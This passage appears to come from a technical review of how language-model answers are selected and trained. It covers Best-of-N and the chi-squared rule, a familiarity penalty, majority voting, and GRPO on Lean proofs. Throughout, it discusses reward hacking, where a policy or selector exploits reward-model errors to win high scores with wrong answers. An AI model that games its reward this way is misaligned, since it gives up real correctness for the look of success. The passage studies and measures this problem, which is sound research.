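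To apply the rule, the system draws N answers and uses their scores to estimate t. It then goes through the answers in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its margin over t, and returns the first one it accepts. An answer's chance of acceptance depends on its score, not on how strange it is. The rule protects against exploits by spreading the choice over many high-scoring answers. In a pool of 8,192 with β at 0.1, Best-of-N would certainly choose a single answer that outscores all the others, but under this rule that answer has at most about a 0.13% chance of selection, whether it is an exploit or a discovery.

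Huang and colleagues tested the rule with several language models and four reward models, using about 20,000 responses to each question. The table shows results for Mistral-7B, an open language model, on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder problems). Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy relative to taking a single response. N was 8,192, and the χ² rule used the best β they found.

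| Reward model | GSM8K, χ² rule | GSM8K, Best-of-N | MATH, χ² rule | MATH, Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4.2 | −12.1 | +10.3 | −20.1 |
| GEMMA-RM | +25.4 | +22.5 | +46.2 | +47.5 |
| LLAMA-RM | +57.3 | +58.3 | +129.6 | +133.1 |
| ARMO-RM | +53.2 | +63.7 | +91.4 | +102.1 |

With OASST, the weakest reward model, the χ² rule gave about 18% more correct answers on GSM8K than Best-of-N did, but with ARMO-RM it gave about 6% fewer. The standard errors on GSM8K are around two points, so both differences are well established. On MATH the standard errors are 7 to 12 points, so the ARMO-RM result there is uncertain.

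With ARMO-RM on GSM8K, the χ² rule's restraint measurably hurt performance. Huang and colleagues examined ARMO-RM's scores for one GSM8K question, using responses from a different language model, and found that no wrong answer scored as high as the best-scoring correct one. A larger pool can then only help Best-of-N, and they concede that their rule may be overly conservative. However, the table does not show that the correct answers it missed were rare, because the χ² rule also loses when it accepts an ordinary wrong answer with a fairly good score before it reaches a correct one with a better score.

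These benchmarks are also unlikely to reveal the χ² rule's main theoretical advantage. Huang and colleagues' theory predicts that Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal when every answer is either right or wrong. They expect a larger difference between the two methods on tasks that grade the quality of a whole proof, but they did not test any.

### When the measure of success ignores exceptional answers

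Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the case against Best-of-N depends on what one wants to maximise. They observe that well-tuned Best-of-N mostly beat the χ² rule, which Block had also worked on, in practice, either in quality or in the number of samples needed. They replace expected reward with win rate, the chance that the selected answer is better than a random answer from a comparison model, with ties counting half. In the main analysis, the comparison model is the reference model.

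Sriraman and Block measure the reward model's error in a matching way, by how often it ranks a pair of ordinary answers wrongly. They prove that Best-of-N with the right N is then optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that the χ² rule's shortfall in win rate can be any number of times larger than that of a simpler rule, which picks at random from the top-scoring 1/M of the N answers. The simpler rule's guarantee does not worsen as N grows, because no answer can become more than about M times as likely as it was. But with N at 512 and M at 64, the simpler rule picks from the top eight answers, so if only the highest-scoring one is correct, it picks that answer one time in eight.

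Win rate is a reasonable measure for chatbots, because developers often learn only which of two responses a person prefers, but it is a poor measure for rare but superior answers. An answer better than 99% of ordinary ones has a win rate of 0.99, and an answer better than 99.99% has a win rate of 0.9999. Choosing the first over the second lowers the win rate by less than 0.01, even if the second solves an open problem and the first is merely competent. Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier lower bounds do not apply to win rate because a few improbable answers with very high rewards can greatly change the expected reward but hardly affect the win rate.

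### A penalty for each response

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that the χ² rule is too conservative because it treats all unfamiliar responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They say this prevents it from selecting better responses that are only slightly out-of-distribution. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF* (2025) similarly criticizes the KL penalty in training for ruling out policies far from the data, and proposes making the reward model itself pessimistic instead.

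Yu and colleagues' method, caution, lowers each response's score according to how unfamiliar the response looks. It reverses a technique called curiosity, in which a system trains a network to predict some feature of its surroundings and seeks out situations where the prediction fails, since failure suggests the situation is new. Caution instead penalizes responses for which the prediction fails.

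The method starts with the reward model's early layers, which turn a question and response into a list of numbers, or features, that later layers use to produce a score. Yu and colleagues freeze these layers and train a second network, the predictor, to produce the same features. Its training examples are ordinary responses from the language model, and it needs no labels saying which are correct. It should learn to match the features of typical responses and do worse on unusual ones. The final score is

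r̂(y) − w · ‖P(y) − T(y)‖²

where T(y) is the list of features from the reward model, P(y) is the predictor's version, and w is the weight of the penalty. The system returns the response with the highest final score.

Selection gets worse if the predictor is too accurate. The versions that reproduced the features most accurately gave final accuracies of 78.4% and 80.2% on GSM8K, against 81.3% to 82.2% for simpler versions with about twice the error. Yu and colleagues argue that a very capable predictor also reproduces the features of unusual responses, so its error no longer identifies them as unusual. The choice of features matters more. When they replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, final accuracy never exceeded 74.9%.

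The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, with N from 1 to 512. The reward model came from the OpenAssistant project but was not the same OASST model that Huang and colleagues list. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K's training questions, then tested it on GSM8K's test questions, MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics). The table gives each method's accuracy in percent, first at its best N and then at N = 512.

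| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

Caution clearly reduced reward hacking, raising accuracy on GSM8K by 9.6 percentage points at N = 512. Yu and colleagues' headline gains of 4.2% and 15.5% are relative. The 4.2% gain compares caution's peak accuracy of 82.6% with the reward model's peak of 79.3%, a difference of 3.3 points. The 15.5% gain compares caution's peak with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. Comparing both methods at N = 512 gives a relative gain of 13.4%. Yu and colleagues also write that caution improves steadily as N grows, but their table shows its accuracy falling 1.5 points from its peak.

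On GSM8K at N = 512, selecting the most familiar response regardless of its reward scored 80.3%, so the penalty alone accounts for 8.8 of the 9.6 points gained. On the other two benchmarks, adding the reward model to the penalty made the results worse, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the reward model becoming misleading on harder problems. The best penalty weight on GSM8K was 0.8. Yu and colleagues label a weight of 1 as penalty only, so the experiments appear to use a weighted average in which 0.8 gives unfamiliarity four times as much influence as the reward, once both are on the same scale.

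Caution relies so heavily on familiarity that it might be expected to discard good unfamiliar responses. Yu and colleagues say the χ² rule does this. They compare the two rules on GSM8K in a plot and conclude that caution resists reward hacking better. That comparison is of overall accuracy, so it does not establish that caution keeps more of the correct unfamiliar responses.

### What the penalty detects

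The published examples suggest that much of the penalty's success may come from detecting responses that lack the required answer format. For GSM8K, the language model was instructed to end with four hash signs followed by the final number. Yu and colleagues print six full responses to four questions, and the hash signs appear in all three correct responses and none of the three wrong ones.

One question asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts of laundry. Raymond does half as much as Sarah, but one response halves David's amount instead and gets 50 pounds, when the right answer is 100. This response ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. Yu and colleagues say the predictor probably rated it as unusual because it ignored the required format. The penalty moved a correct, properly formatted response to a question about a pet shop from 976th to first.

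In the other two wrong responses, the language model treats a monthly interest rate as a yearly one and counts the same birds twice. These are reasoning errors, but we can't tell from the examples whether the predictor reacted to them. Yu and colleagues also cite format when explaining the results for the penalty alone. They write that on easier problems, most responses contain the correct answer but some do not present it as required, and the penalty at least filters those out.

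The results on BIG-Bench Hard fit this reading. The predictor was trained only on responses to GSM8K's grade-school maths problems, so "familiar" there means similar to those responses. It may have learned to recognise concise responses that end in the expected way, but it probably did not learn to recognise sound reasoning about other subjects.

A direct test would be to remove every response without the hash signs, then run Best-of-N on the rest with and without the penalty. If most of the 9.6-point gain disappeared, a one-line format check could do most of what the penalty does on GSM8K, and it would not reject a correct response for using an unusual method.

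Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats Best-of-N in a simplified mathematical setting, but their assumptions rule out unfamiliar features that improve a response. They represent each response as a list of numbers with a familiar part and an unfamiliar part. The true reward depends only on the familiar part. The learned reward scores that part correctly but adds spurious credit or blame for the unfamiliar part. The theorem also requires the penalty to be at least as large as any credit the reward model could give for unfamiliar features, so those features can never raise a response's final score, apart from a small error in detecting them. This does no harm if unfamiliar features have no value, as the theorem assumes, but the same penalty would remove the credit for an unfamiliar idea that made a proof better.

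### Counting the correct responses that caution rejects

Neither the main paper nor its appendices report how many correct but unfamiliar responses caution rejected. The appendices include scatter plots of reward against familiarity for individual problems, with correct and incorrect responses in different colours, but no totals. The accuracy figures give only the net change, which is the share of problems on which caution replaced a wrong choice with a correct one minus the share on which it did the reverse.

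At N = 512 on GSM8K, that difference is 9.6 points. Caution was wrong on 18.9% of problems, so it spoiled at most that share. The published accuracies are therefore compatible with anything from 9.6% of problems corrected and none spoiled to 28.5% corrected and 18.9% spoiled.

To find the true figure, a researcher would grade all 512 responses to each problem and record which one each rule selects. They would count problems rather than responses, because rejecting an unfamiliar correct response does no harm if the system returns another correct one. The harm from the penalty is the share of problems on which the reward model alone would have selected a correct response and the penalized rule did not. Splitting those problems by whether the rejected response followed the answer format would separate formatting errors from unusual reasoning.

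The most informative problems would be those where every correct response in the pool is less familiar than most of the wrong ones. If selection with the penalty usually fails on these problems and selection by the reward model alone often succeeds, the penalty is discarding rare correct answers. If both fail, the reward model also scores a wrong answer above the correct ones, so removing the penalty would not recover them.

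Even this count would measure only correctness. GSM8K gives a clumsy solution and an elegant one the same score if both reach the right number, so it cannot reveal the loss of an answer that is better than other correct ones. Measuring that loss requires a task with graded results, such as writing programs that are tested for correctness and ranked by speed. A researcher could then compare the fastest correct program in the pool with the one selected under the penalty, and see whether the gap in speed grows as the fastest program becomes less familiar.

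## Majority voting and correct answers in the minority

A system can choose an answer without a reward model by having a language model solve the same problem many times, with some randomness, and returning the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method, called self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. PaLM-540B, a large Google model, solved 56.5% of GSM8K's word problems when it wrote one solution and took the most likely word at each step. A vote over 40 sampled solutions raised that to 74.4%.

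Self-consistency scores an answer only by its typicality under the model's own distribution. With enough samples, it returns the final answer the model is most likely to give, so a correct answer loses if the model gives some wrong answer more often. It compares only final answers, so a solution that reaches the usual answer by an unusual method still adds a full vote. Self-consistency also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it does not directly apply to essays or proofs.

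### When more samples help

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct solutions tend to agree on the final answer even when they take different routes, while wrong solutions scatter. The correct answer can then win with less than half of the votes, as long as it gets more than any single wrong answer. Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time, makes one common mistake, and otherwise gives scattered wrong answers. The table shows roughly how often the vote is right, depending on how common that mistake is.

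| Samples | Common mistake at 20% | Common mistake at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 64 | 87% | 17% |
| 256 | 99% | 3% |

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a bound for the favourable case. If there are M possible answers and the correct one is more probable than each wrong one by at least θ, then the vote over n independent samples is wrong with probability at most

(M − 1) · exp(−nθ²/2)

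Halving the lead θ therefore quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee.

Taking more samples reduces only random sampling error. If a model's training leads it to favour a wrong answer on 20% of questions, a vote over unlimited samples fails on that 20%, because the same training affects every sample. Aksu proves a similar result for yes-or-no questions and any group of voters with shared causes of error. As the group grows, its error rate approaches the probability that the shared causes make each voter more likely wrong than right. Voting across several models helps only if the models make different mistakes. If the correctness of any two voters has a correlation of 0.1, the share of correct votes among a thousand of them varies about as much as among ten independent voters.

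*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's stable preference for particular wrong answers is enough to explain why its wrong votes agree. For each question, the researchers estimated how often a model gave each answer in its other runs, then simulated independent votes with those frequencies. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement among wrong votes on both AIME (a competition for strong high-school mathematicians) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options each). For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 data came from a different sampling procedure, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

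Majority voting can raise average accuracy even when it makes a correct answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per GPQA Diamond question from two small models and compared voting with a single sample. Voting made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because the losses are often small. Voting can lower accuracy by at most five points on a question that a model answers correctly 5% of the time, but can raise it by up to 40 points on one that it answers correctly 60% of the time.

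Strong agreement did not reliably indicate a correct vote either. On the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Agreement was more informative in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which studied agents that take many steps to answer a question. Answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for three of the four models, but left around 40% of the questions unanswered. Voting over runs added at most two points, because an early wrong action often led several runs to the same wrong answer.

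### Rescues and regressions

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) measures how often the samples include a correct answer when the majority vote is wrong, and what happens when a system overrides the vote. Ma and Zhang tested three open reasoning models, R1-8B (a small DeepSeek model), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, on 150 problems from five recent mathematics competitions, with 16 samples per vote. Averaged over the three models, the vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 samples was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the samples included a correct answer 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%).

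As with caution, overall accuracy shows only the net effect. Ma and Zhang call an override a rescue if it corrects a wrong answer and a regression if it spoils a correct one, so

change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) / cases

They then collected eight further answers to each problem and overrode the vote only if at least k of the eight agreed on a different answer. The extra answers came from more reasoning by the same model, from running programs that the same model wrote, or from another model. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Each row for another model is an average over three pairings.

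| Source of the eight answers | k = 5 | k = 6 | k = 7 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, executed programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| A more accurate model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| A less accurate model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More reasoning by the same model changed little because it seldom produced a new consensus. At k = 5, when the original vote was wrong, the new answers repeated the same wrong answer 31% of the time and lacked sufficient agreement 60% of the time.

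Programs repeated the wrong vote only 11% of the time. At k = 5 they produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases, and at k = 6, 2.59 rescues and no regressions. Their main weakness was that many failed to run or gave no usable answer. In a smaller test with gpt-oss-20b, running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict their output led to no overrides. This suggests that the computation itself helped, although the overrides involved only five questions. A program that runs can still solve the wrong problem, so running one is a weaker test than using a checker.

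At k = 5, the more accurate model's answers produced 9.04 rescues and only about 0.4 regressions per 100 cases, but combining the two models did not clearly beat a vote by the more accurate model alone. When Qwen3-30B corrected R1-8B, the combination was right about 83.6% of the time, compared with 84.0% for a vote over Qwen3-30B's eight answers alone, so the 16 answers from R1-8B added computation without measurable benefit. When Qwen3-30B corrected gpt-oss-20b, the combination scored 1.8 points above a 16-sample vote by Qwen3-30B alone, but the confidence interval (−0.7 to +4.4) included zero.

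Requiring more agreement made overrides rarer but not consistently more reliable. With a more accurate model, 84% of overrides were rescues at k = 7 and 54% at k = 8, though the 54% figure is based on five distinct questions. Counting rescues also does not measure how many outvoted answers a system can recover, because the replacement answer may not be among the original 16 samples.

### Systems built to recover outvoted answers

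In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, AggLM, to read eight solutions to a problem and write a final one. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows average accuracy, calculated from their results, over four sets of 30 competition problems. Pass@8 is the score a perfect selector would get.

| Model that wrote the solutions | One solution | Vote over eight | AggLM | Pass@8 |
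|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0% | 42.4% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 65.3% | 68.9% | 74.1% |

AggLM improved most on majority voting when the leading answer had few votes, and did about as well as voting when it had many. Its net gain was about a third of the gap between voting and a perfect selector for the smaller model, and about two-fifths for the larger one. Some of that gain may come from new answers rather than from correct ones that were outvoted. In one published example, all eight solutions were wrong and AggLM combined parts of them into a correct one.

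When Zhao and colleagues trained AggLM only on problems where the majority was wrong, it scored 64.2% on the 2024 AIME with Qwen3-1.7B's solutions, below the 67.9% from majority voting. Adding half as many problems where the majority was right raised the score to 70.7%. A system trained only on majority failures gets little training in recognizing when the majority is right. Zhao and colleagues report overall accuracy, so their results do not show how often AggLM recovered a correct minority answer or how often it overturned a correct majority.

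*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does separate them. Its system, AgentAuditor, merges the matching steps of several agents' solutions into a tree. Where the solutions diverge, a language model compares the next few steps of each branch and picks the better supported one. Yang and colleagues trained this model on pairs of correct and incorrect branches, balanced so that the number of agents behind a branch did not reveal which was correct. The table shows how often each method was right on problems where the majority was right and on problems where only a minority was right. AMC is a set of high-school competition problems.

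| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Language model as judge | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

Whether these trades are worthwhile depends on how common each kind of problem is. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor loses 2.7% of the problems the majority gets right and recovers 65.4% of those only a minority gets right. It therefore beats voting if there is at least one problem of the second kind for every 24 of the first. The ordinary judge would need about three of the second kind for every two of the first. In the full GSM8K test, with three agents that first debated each problem, AgentAuditor scored 87.4% and majority voting scored 83.5%.

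*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a lone dissenting model is right. Three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions, and 686 debates ended in a two-to-one split. The minority was right in 175 of those splits, or 25.5%. Always siding with the minority would have corrected 175 wrong answers but introduced 511 errors. GPT-4o, which read each debate and chose a side, corrected 70 wrong answers and introduced 94 errors, so it did worse than the majority vote.

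He and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on features of the debates, such as how often the agents endorsed each side's reasoning. It made 39 rescues and 9 regressions, a net gain of 1.7 percentage points, but rescued only 22% of correct minorities. The gain may be somewhat inflated because He and colleagues tuned the override threshold separately for each of six benchmarks, using the same questions on which they measured the gain. With the best single threshold for all six, the gain was 1.1 points.

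### Outvoted or never sampled

When a majority vote picks a wrong answer, a correct answer may or may not have been in the pool. The table separates these two cases for Ma and Zhang's results and for Zhao and colleagues' averages.

| Test | Vote right | Correct answer outvoted | Correct answer not sampled | Share of errors due to voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Zhang, three models, 16 samples | 78.4% | 9.3% | 12.3% | 43% |
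| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B, 8 samples | 42.4% | 12.3% | 45.3% | 21% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, 8 samples | 65.3% | 8.8% | 25.9% | 25% |

Missing answers account for more errors than voting does in all three rows, although Ma and Zhang's confidence interval includes an even split. A better selection rule could gain at most the outvoted share, and AggLM gained less than half of that. Voting was more accurate than taking a single solution in both of Zhao and colleagues' tests.

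Whether a correct answer is missing or outvoted depends partly on the number of samples. If a model gives the correct answer 5% of the time, it is missing from 44% of pools of 16 but only 4% of pools of 64. If a wrong answer is more common, the larger pool will usually contain the correct answer, but the vote will still fail. Taking more samples therefore increases both the share of errors due to voting and the number of correct answers a checker could recover. Multiple-choice tests exaggerate this effect because, with four options, a model may produce the correct letter by guessing.

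Training a model on majority votes can make it hardly ever sample an outvoted answer. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model earns a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own samples, without access to the correct answer. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through this training in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, using three small models and two mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, while the models learned to solve only 0.7% that they could not solve before.

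For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, average accuracy nevertheless rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because training made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. On problems where the model got worse or was wrong throughout, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none by the final third of training. Lin and colleagues raised accuracy to 55.8% by giving a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes, as long as the winning answer was still changing often. A correct answer with less than a quarter of the votes still received no reward.

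## Training theorem provers: rare correct proofs that go unreinforced

Test-time reinforcement learning can eliminate a correct answer because it rewards agreement instead of correctness. Formal theorem proving avoids this problem. A model writes proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step, and earns a reward only if the whole proof is valid. This leaves almost no scoring errors to exploit, so if training still fails to reinforce rare correct proofs (those the model is unlikely to generate), reward hacking cannot be the reason.

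### How GRPO learns from a group of proofs

Most training of this kind uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each theorem, the model writes a group of attempted proofs. Lean gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not. GRPO then converts the rewards into advantages, which compare each attempt with the rest of its group:

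A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 32 attempts are valid. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each valid proof has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failed attempt about −0.38. If only one attempt is valid, its advantage is about 5.57. If all attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem. Valid proofs in the same group always have the same advantage, however rare each one is.

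Training then makes attempts with positive advantages likelier and the others less likely. Let ρ be an attempt's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. GRPO maximises the group's average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a valid proof stops affecting the update once it is 20% likelier than before, so a single batch cannot change the model too much.

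The KL term is the only explicit typicality penalty in GRPO, but sampling also puts rare proofs at a disadvantage. A proof with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 3% chance of appearing in a group of 32 samples. In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that, in a simplified version of GRPO, the reward directly changes the probabilities of only the sampled answers. The probability of an unsampled answer may still shift because the same network produces all the answers, but the shift does not depend on whether that answer is correct.

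### The rarest valid proofs gain least

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, tested what GRPO does to rare proofs when the model samples them. They started with a DeepSeek model already trained on examples to write Lean proofs. Their 9,600 training theorems came mostly from Lean Workbook, a large collection of problems that a program had translated into Lean. They chose theorems for which an earlier search had found proofs using a great deal of compute. The model made 32 attempts at each theorem and went through the set once.

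They then tested the model on 200 other theorems. GRPO substantially raised pass@N for N from 1 to 16, but the gain shrank as N increased, and at large N the trained model did worse than the original. The tests went up to N = 512, and the figures towards that limit are the least certain, since pass@512 comes from a single set of 512 attempts per theorem and one theorem changes the result by half a percentage point.

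If training helped only common proofs, we would expect pass@N to rise at small N but not at large N. Suppose one round of training makes every valid proof of a theorem 20% more likely. If the model already succeeds half the time, its pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, but its pass@512 stays at nearly 100%. If it succeeds once in 512 attempts, pass@1 hardly changes and pass@512 rises from about 63% to 70%. Improving pass@N therefore depends mostly on theorems that the model proves about once in N attempts.

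For each of the first 800 training theorems, He and colleagues ranked the 32 attempted proofs by their probability under the original model. They then checked whether each valid proof had become more likely by the end of training. The most likely valid proofs had often become more likely still, but the rarest almost never had. They call this rank bias. A proof's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so a long proof tends to rank low even if its idea is ordinary. The ranking therefore does not show whether the rarest proofs used unusual methods.

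This bias does not follow from GRPO's formula. Valid proofs in a group have equal advantages, and a 20% increase takes less probability away from other answers when the starting probability is small. He and colleagues suspect that the optimiser, which adjusts the network's weights, causes the bias. They found the same bias in a toy problem with 128 possible actions and no proofs, so it is not specific to Lean.

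Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, offer a more specific explanation. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 30% of the time and by a rare one 3% of the time. A group of 32 attempts will contain about ten solutions by the common method and one by the rare one. Each correct solution has the same advantage, so the common method gets about ten times as much reinforcement and becomes even more common in the next group. Once the rare method's probability falls well below 1 in 32, most groups contain no example of it, and it has little chance of recovering. In a small simulation, this happened even when all correct answers started out equally likely. One answer gained an early lead by chance, and training increased that lead until the answer almost completely dominated. Lochab and colleagues ran their experiments with no KL penalty, so the penalty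 cannot have caused the collapse they observed.

### A larger reward for unlikely proofs

He and colleagues responded with an "unlikeliness reward", which reverses the usual direction of a typicality penalty. They rank the 32 attempts in a group from 0 (the likeliest under the current model) to 31 (the least likely). A failed attempt still earns 0, and a valid proof earns

1 − 0.25 · (32 − rank) / 32

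A valid proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the most likely and about 0.99 if it is the rarest. Suppose the valid proofs have ranks 0 (the most likely), 1, 2 and 31 (the rarest). Under ordinary GRPO, each has an advantage of 2.65. With the new reward, the most likely proof has an advantage of about 2.38 and the rarest about 3.27, so training reinforces the rarest about 37% more strongly than the most likely.

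The effect is stronger on easy theorems. If 31 of the 32 attempts are valid and only the least likely one fails, the mean reward is about 0.84. The 12 likeliest valid proofs earn less than that, so their advantages are negative and training makes them less likely. He and colleagues write that correctness determines the direction of each update, but their formula does not guarantee this once about 28 of the 32 attempts are valid. A model can lose some probability on one common proof of an easy theorem without much harm. This loss may help explain why the variety of the model's proofs fell early in training and then recovered, while it kept falling under the other versions.

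The revised training also made two updates on each batch instead of one. The first update can push common proofs up to the clipping limit, so that the second acts mainly on rarer ones. The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version solved with 32 attempts. Training used each theorem only once, so the model had not trained on a theorem before attempting it.

| Training | Updates per batch | KL coefficient | Theorems solved |
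|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| GRPO, more updates | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| GRPO, more updates | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, more updates | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

The full revision solved 205 more theorems than standard GRPO, and adding the unlikeliness reward accounted for 57 of them. The same settings without the reward solved 8,008, which is 148 more than standard GRPO. Using the reward with one update per batch worked about as well as adding a second update without it (8,023 theorems against 8,008), and it took less time, since each update takes about 70 seconds per batch. Each version has only one count, so a difference that small means little.

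On the 200 held-out theorems, the unlikeliness reward substantially improved pass@N at large N and slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, the revised method reached a pass@128 of 88.8%, up from the starting model's 83.1%. DeepSeek's own prover, trained with GRPO from the same starting model, scored 87.5%. The margins of error are just under one point, so the revised method was not clearly better than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's result also shows that GRPO can improve on its starting model even when the number of attempts is large, although 128 attempts is well short of 512.

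### How a KL penalty can protect rare proofs

He and colleagues raised the KL coefficient from 0.02 to 0.10 because the original model's proofs were varied, and a stronger penalty helped keep pass@N from falling. In a control run that changed only the KL coefficient, pass@N at large N no longer deteriorated, but it did not rise much above the original model's, and the rarest valid proofs still seldom became more likely.

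A KL penalty resists any increase in a rare correct answer's probability, but it also resists a decrease when more common answers become more likely. In this experiment, the second effect mattered more. The unlikeliness reward pushed the probability of rare correct answers up, which the penalty could not do.

Researchers disagree about whether training with a KL penalty leads to mode collapse by design or only when the penalty is too weak. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the collapse is by design, because the optimal policy preserves the reference model's ratio between two equally rewarded answers at any penalty strength. With unequal rewards and a weak penalty, the optimum is even more lopsided. At a penalty coefficient of β = 0.001, a commonly used value, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two answers that are equally likely under the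 reference model more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

GX-Chen and colleagues illustrated the problem by training a small language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across different penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the original model was more likely to output. The formula predicts less collapse than this, because its optimum keeps the original ratio between the two numbers. Any run that settled on 2 reversed which number was more likely. The experiment shows that a KL penalty may fail to prevent collapse, but the way training proceeds must explain part of the result.

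Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), gives every sufficiently good answer y the reward

r(z) + β · ( log p₀(z) − log p₀(y) )

where z is the good answer in the batch that the reference model finds likeliest. The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference, so the optimum gives all good answers equal probability. At β = 0.1, an answer 1,000 times rarer than z gets a bonus of about 0.69. With MARA, many runs learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often. When GX-Chen and colleagues used it to train models that design drug molecules, the number of distinct high-scoring molecules rose by 4% to 12%, but a count of structurally different groups did not improve.

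*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* uses the same formula but presents its optimum as desirable. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the "filtered model", which is the reference model with all wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up. If 1% of a model's attempts are valid, filtering makes every valid proof, including the rarest, 100 times more likely and preserves their proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues would call this distribution collapsed if one proof were far more common than the others, whereas *Binary Rewards* uses "collapse" to mean failing to reach the filtered model.

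A toy example shows how that failure can occur. A model writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and is rewarded if the last digit matches the first. Each digit depends only on the one before it, so the model cannot reproduce the filtered distribution. At β = 0.2, it gives 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1, 97% to 000 alone. The filtered model would give about half of its probability to the six valid sequences in which the middle digit differs from the other two. A model able to represent the filtered distribution also collapsed when trained with a very weak penalty from the start. Training it first with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse. The paper presents this mechanism as a qualitative prediction for real language models, not a guarantee.

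The proof experiments fit this second account better. At the ideal optimum, every valid proof of a training theorem should become likelier by the same factor. He and colleagues found that the rarest proofs hardly ever became likelier, so their model was far from that optimum. A stronger penalty also reduced the damage, which is expected if the original was too weak. GX-Chen and colleagues are still right that no setting of β would raise a rare proof's probability relative to a common one's if both earn the same reward.

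*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward. On this view, the KL penalty only counteracts a pressure created by the objective itself, so developers must tune it carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it. The model then tends to give each outcome a probability proportional to its reward, so preventing collapse no longer requires a KL penalty.

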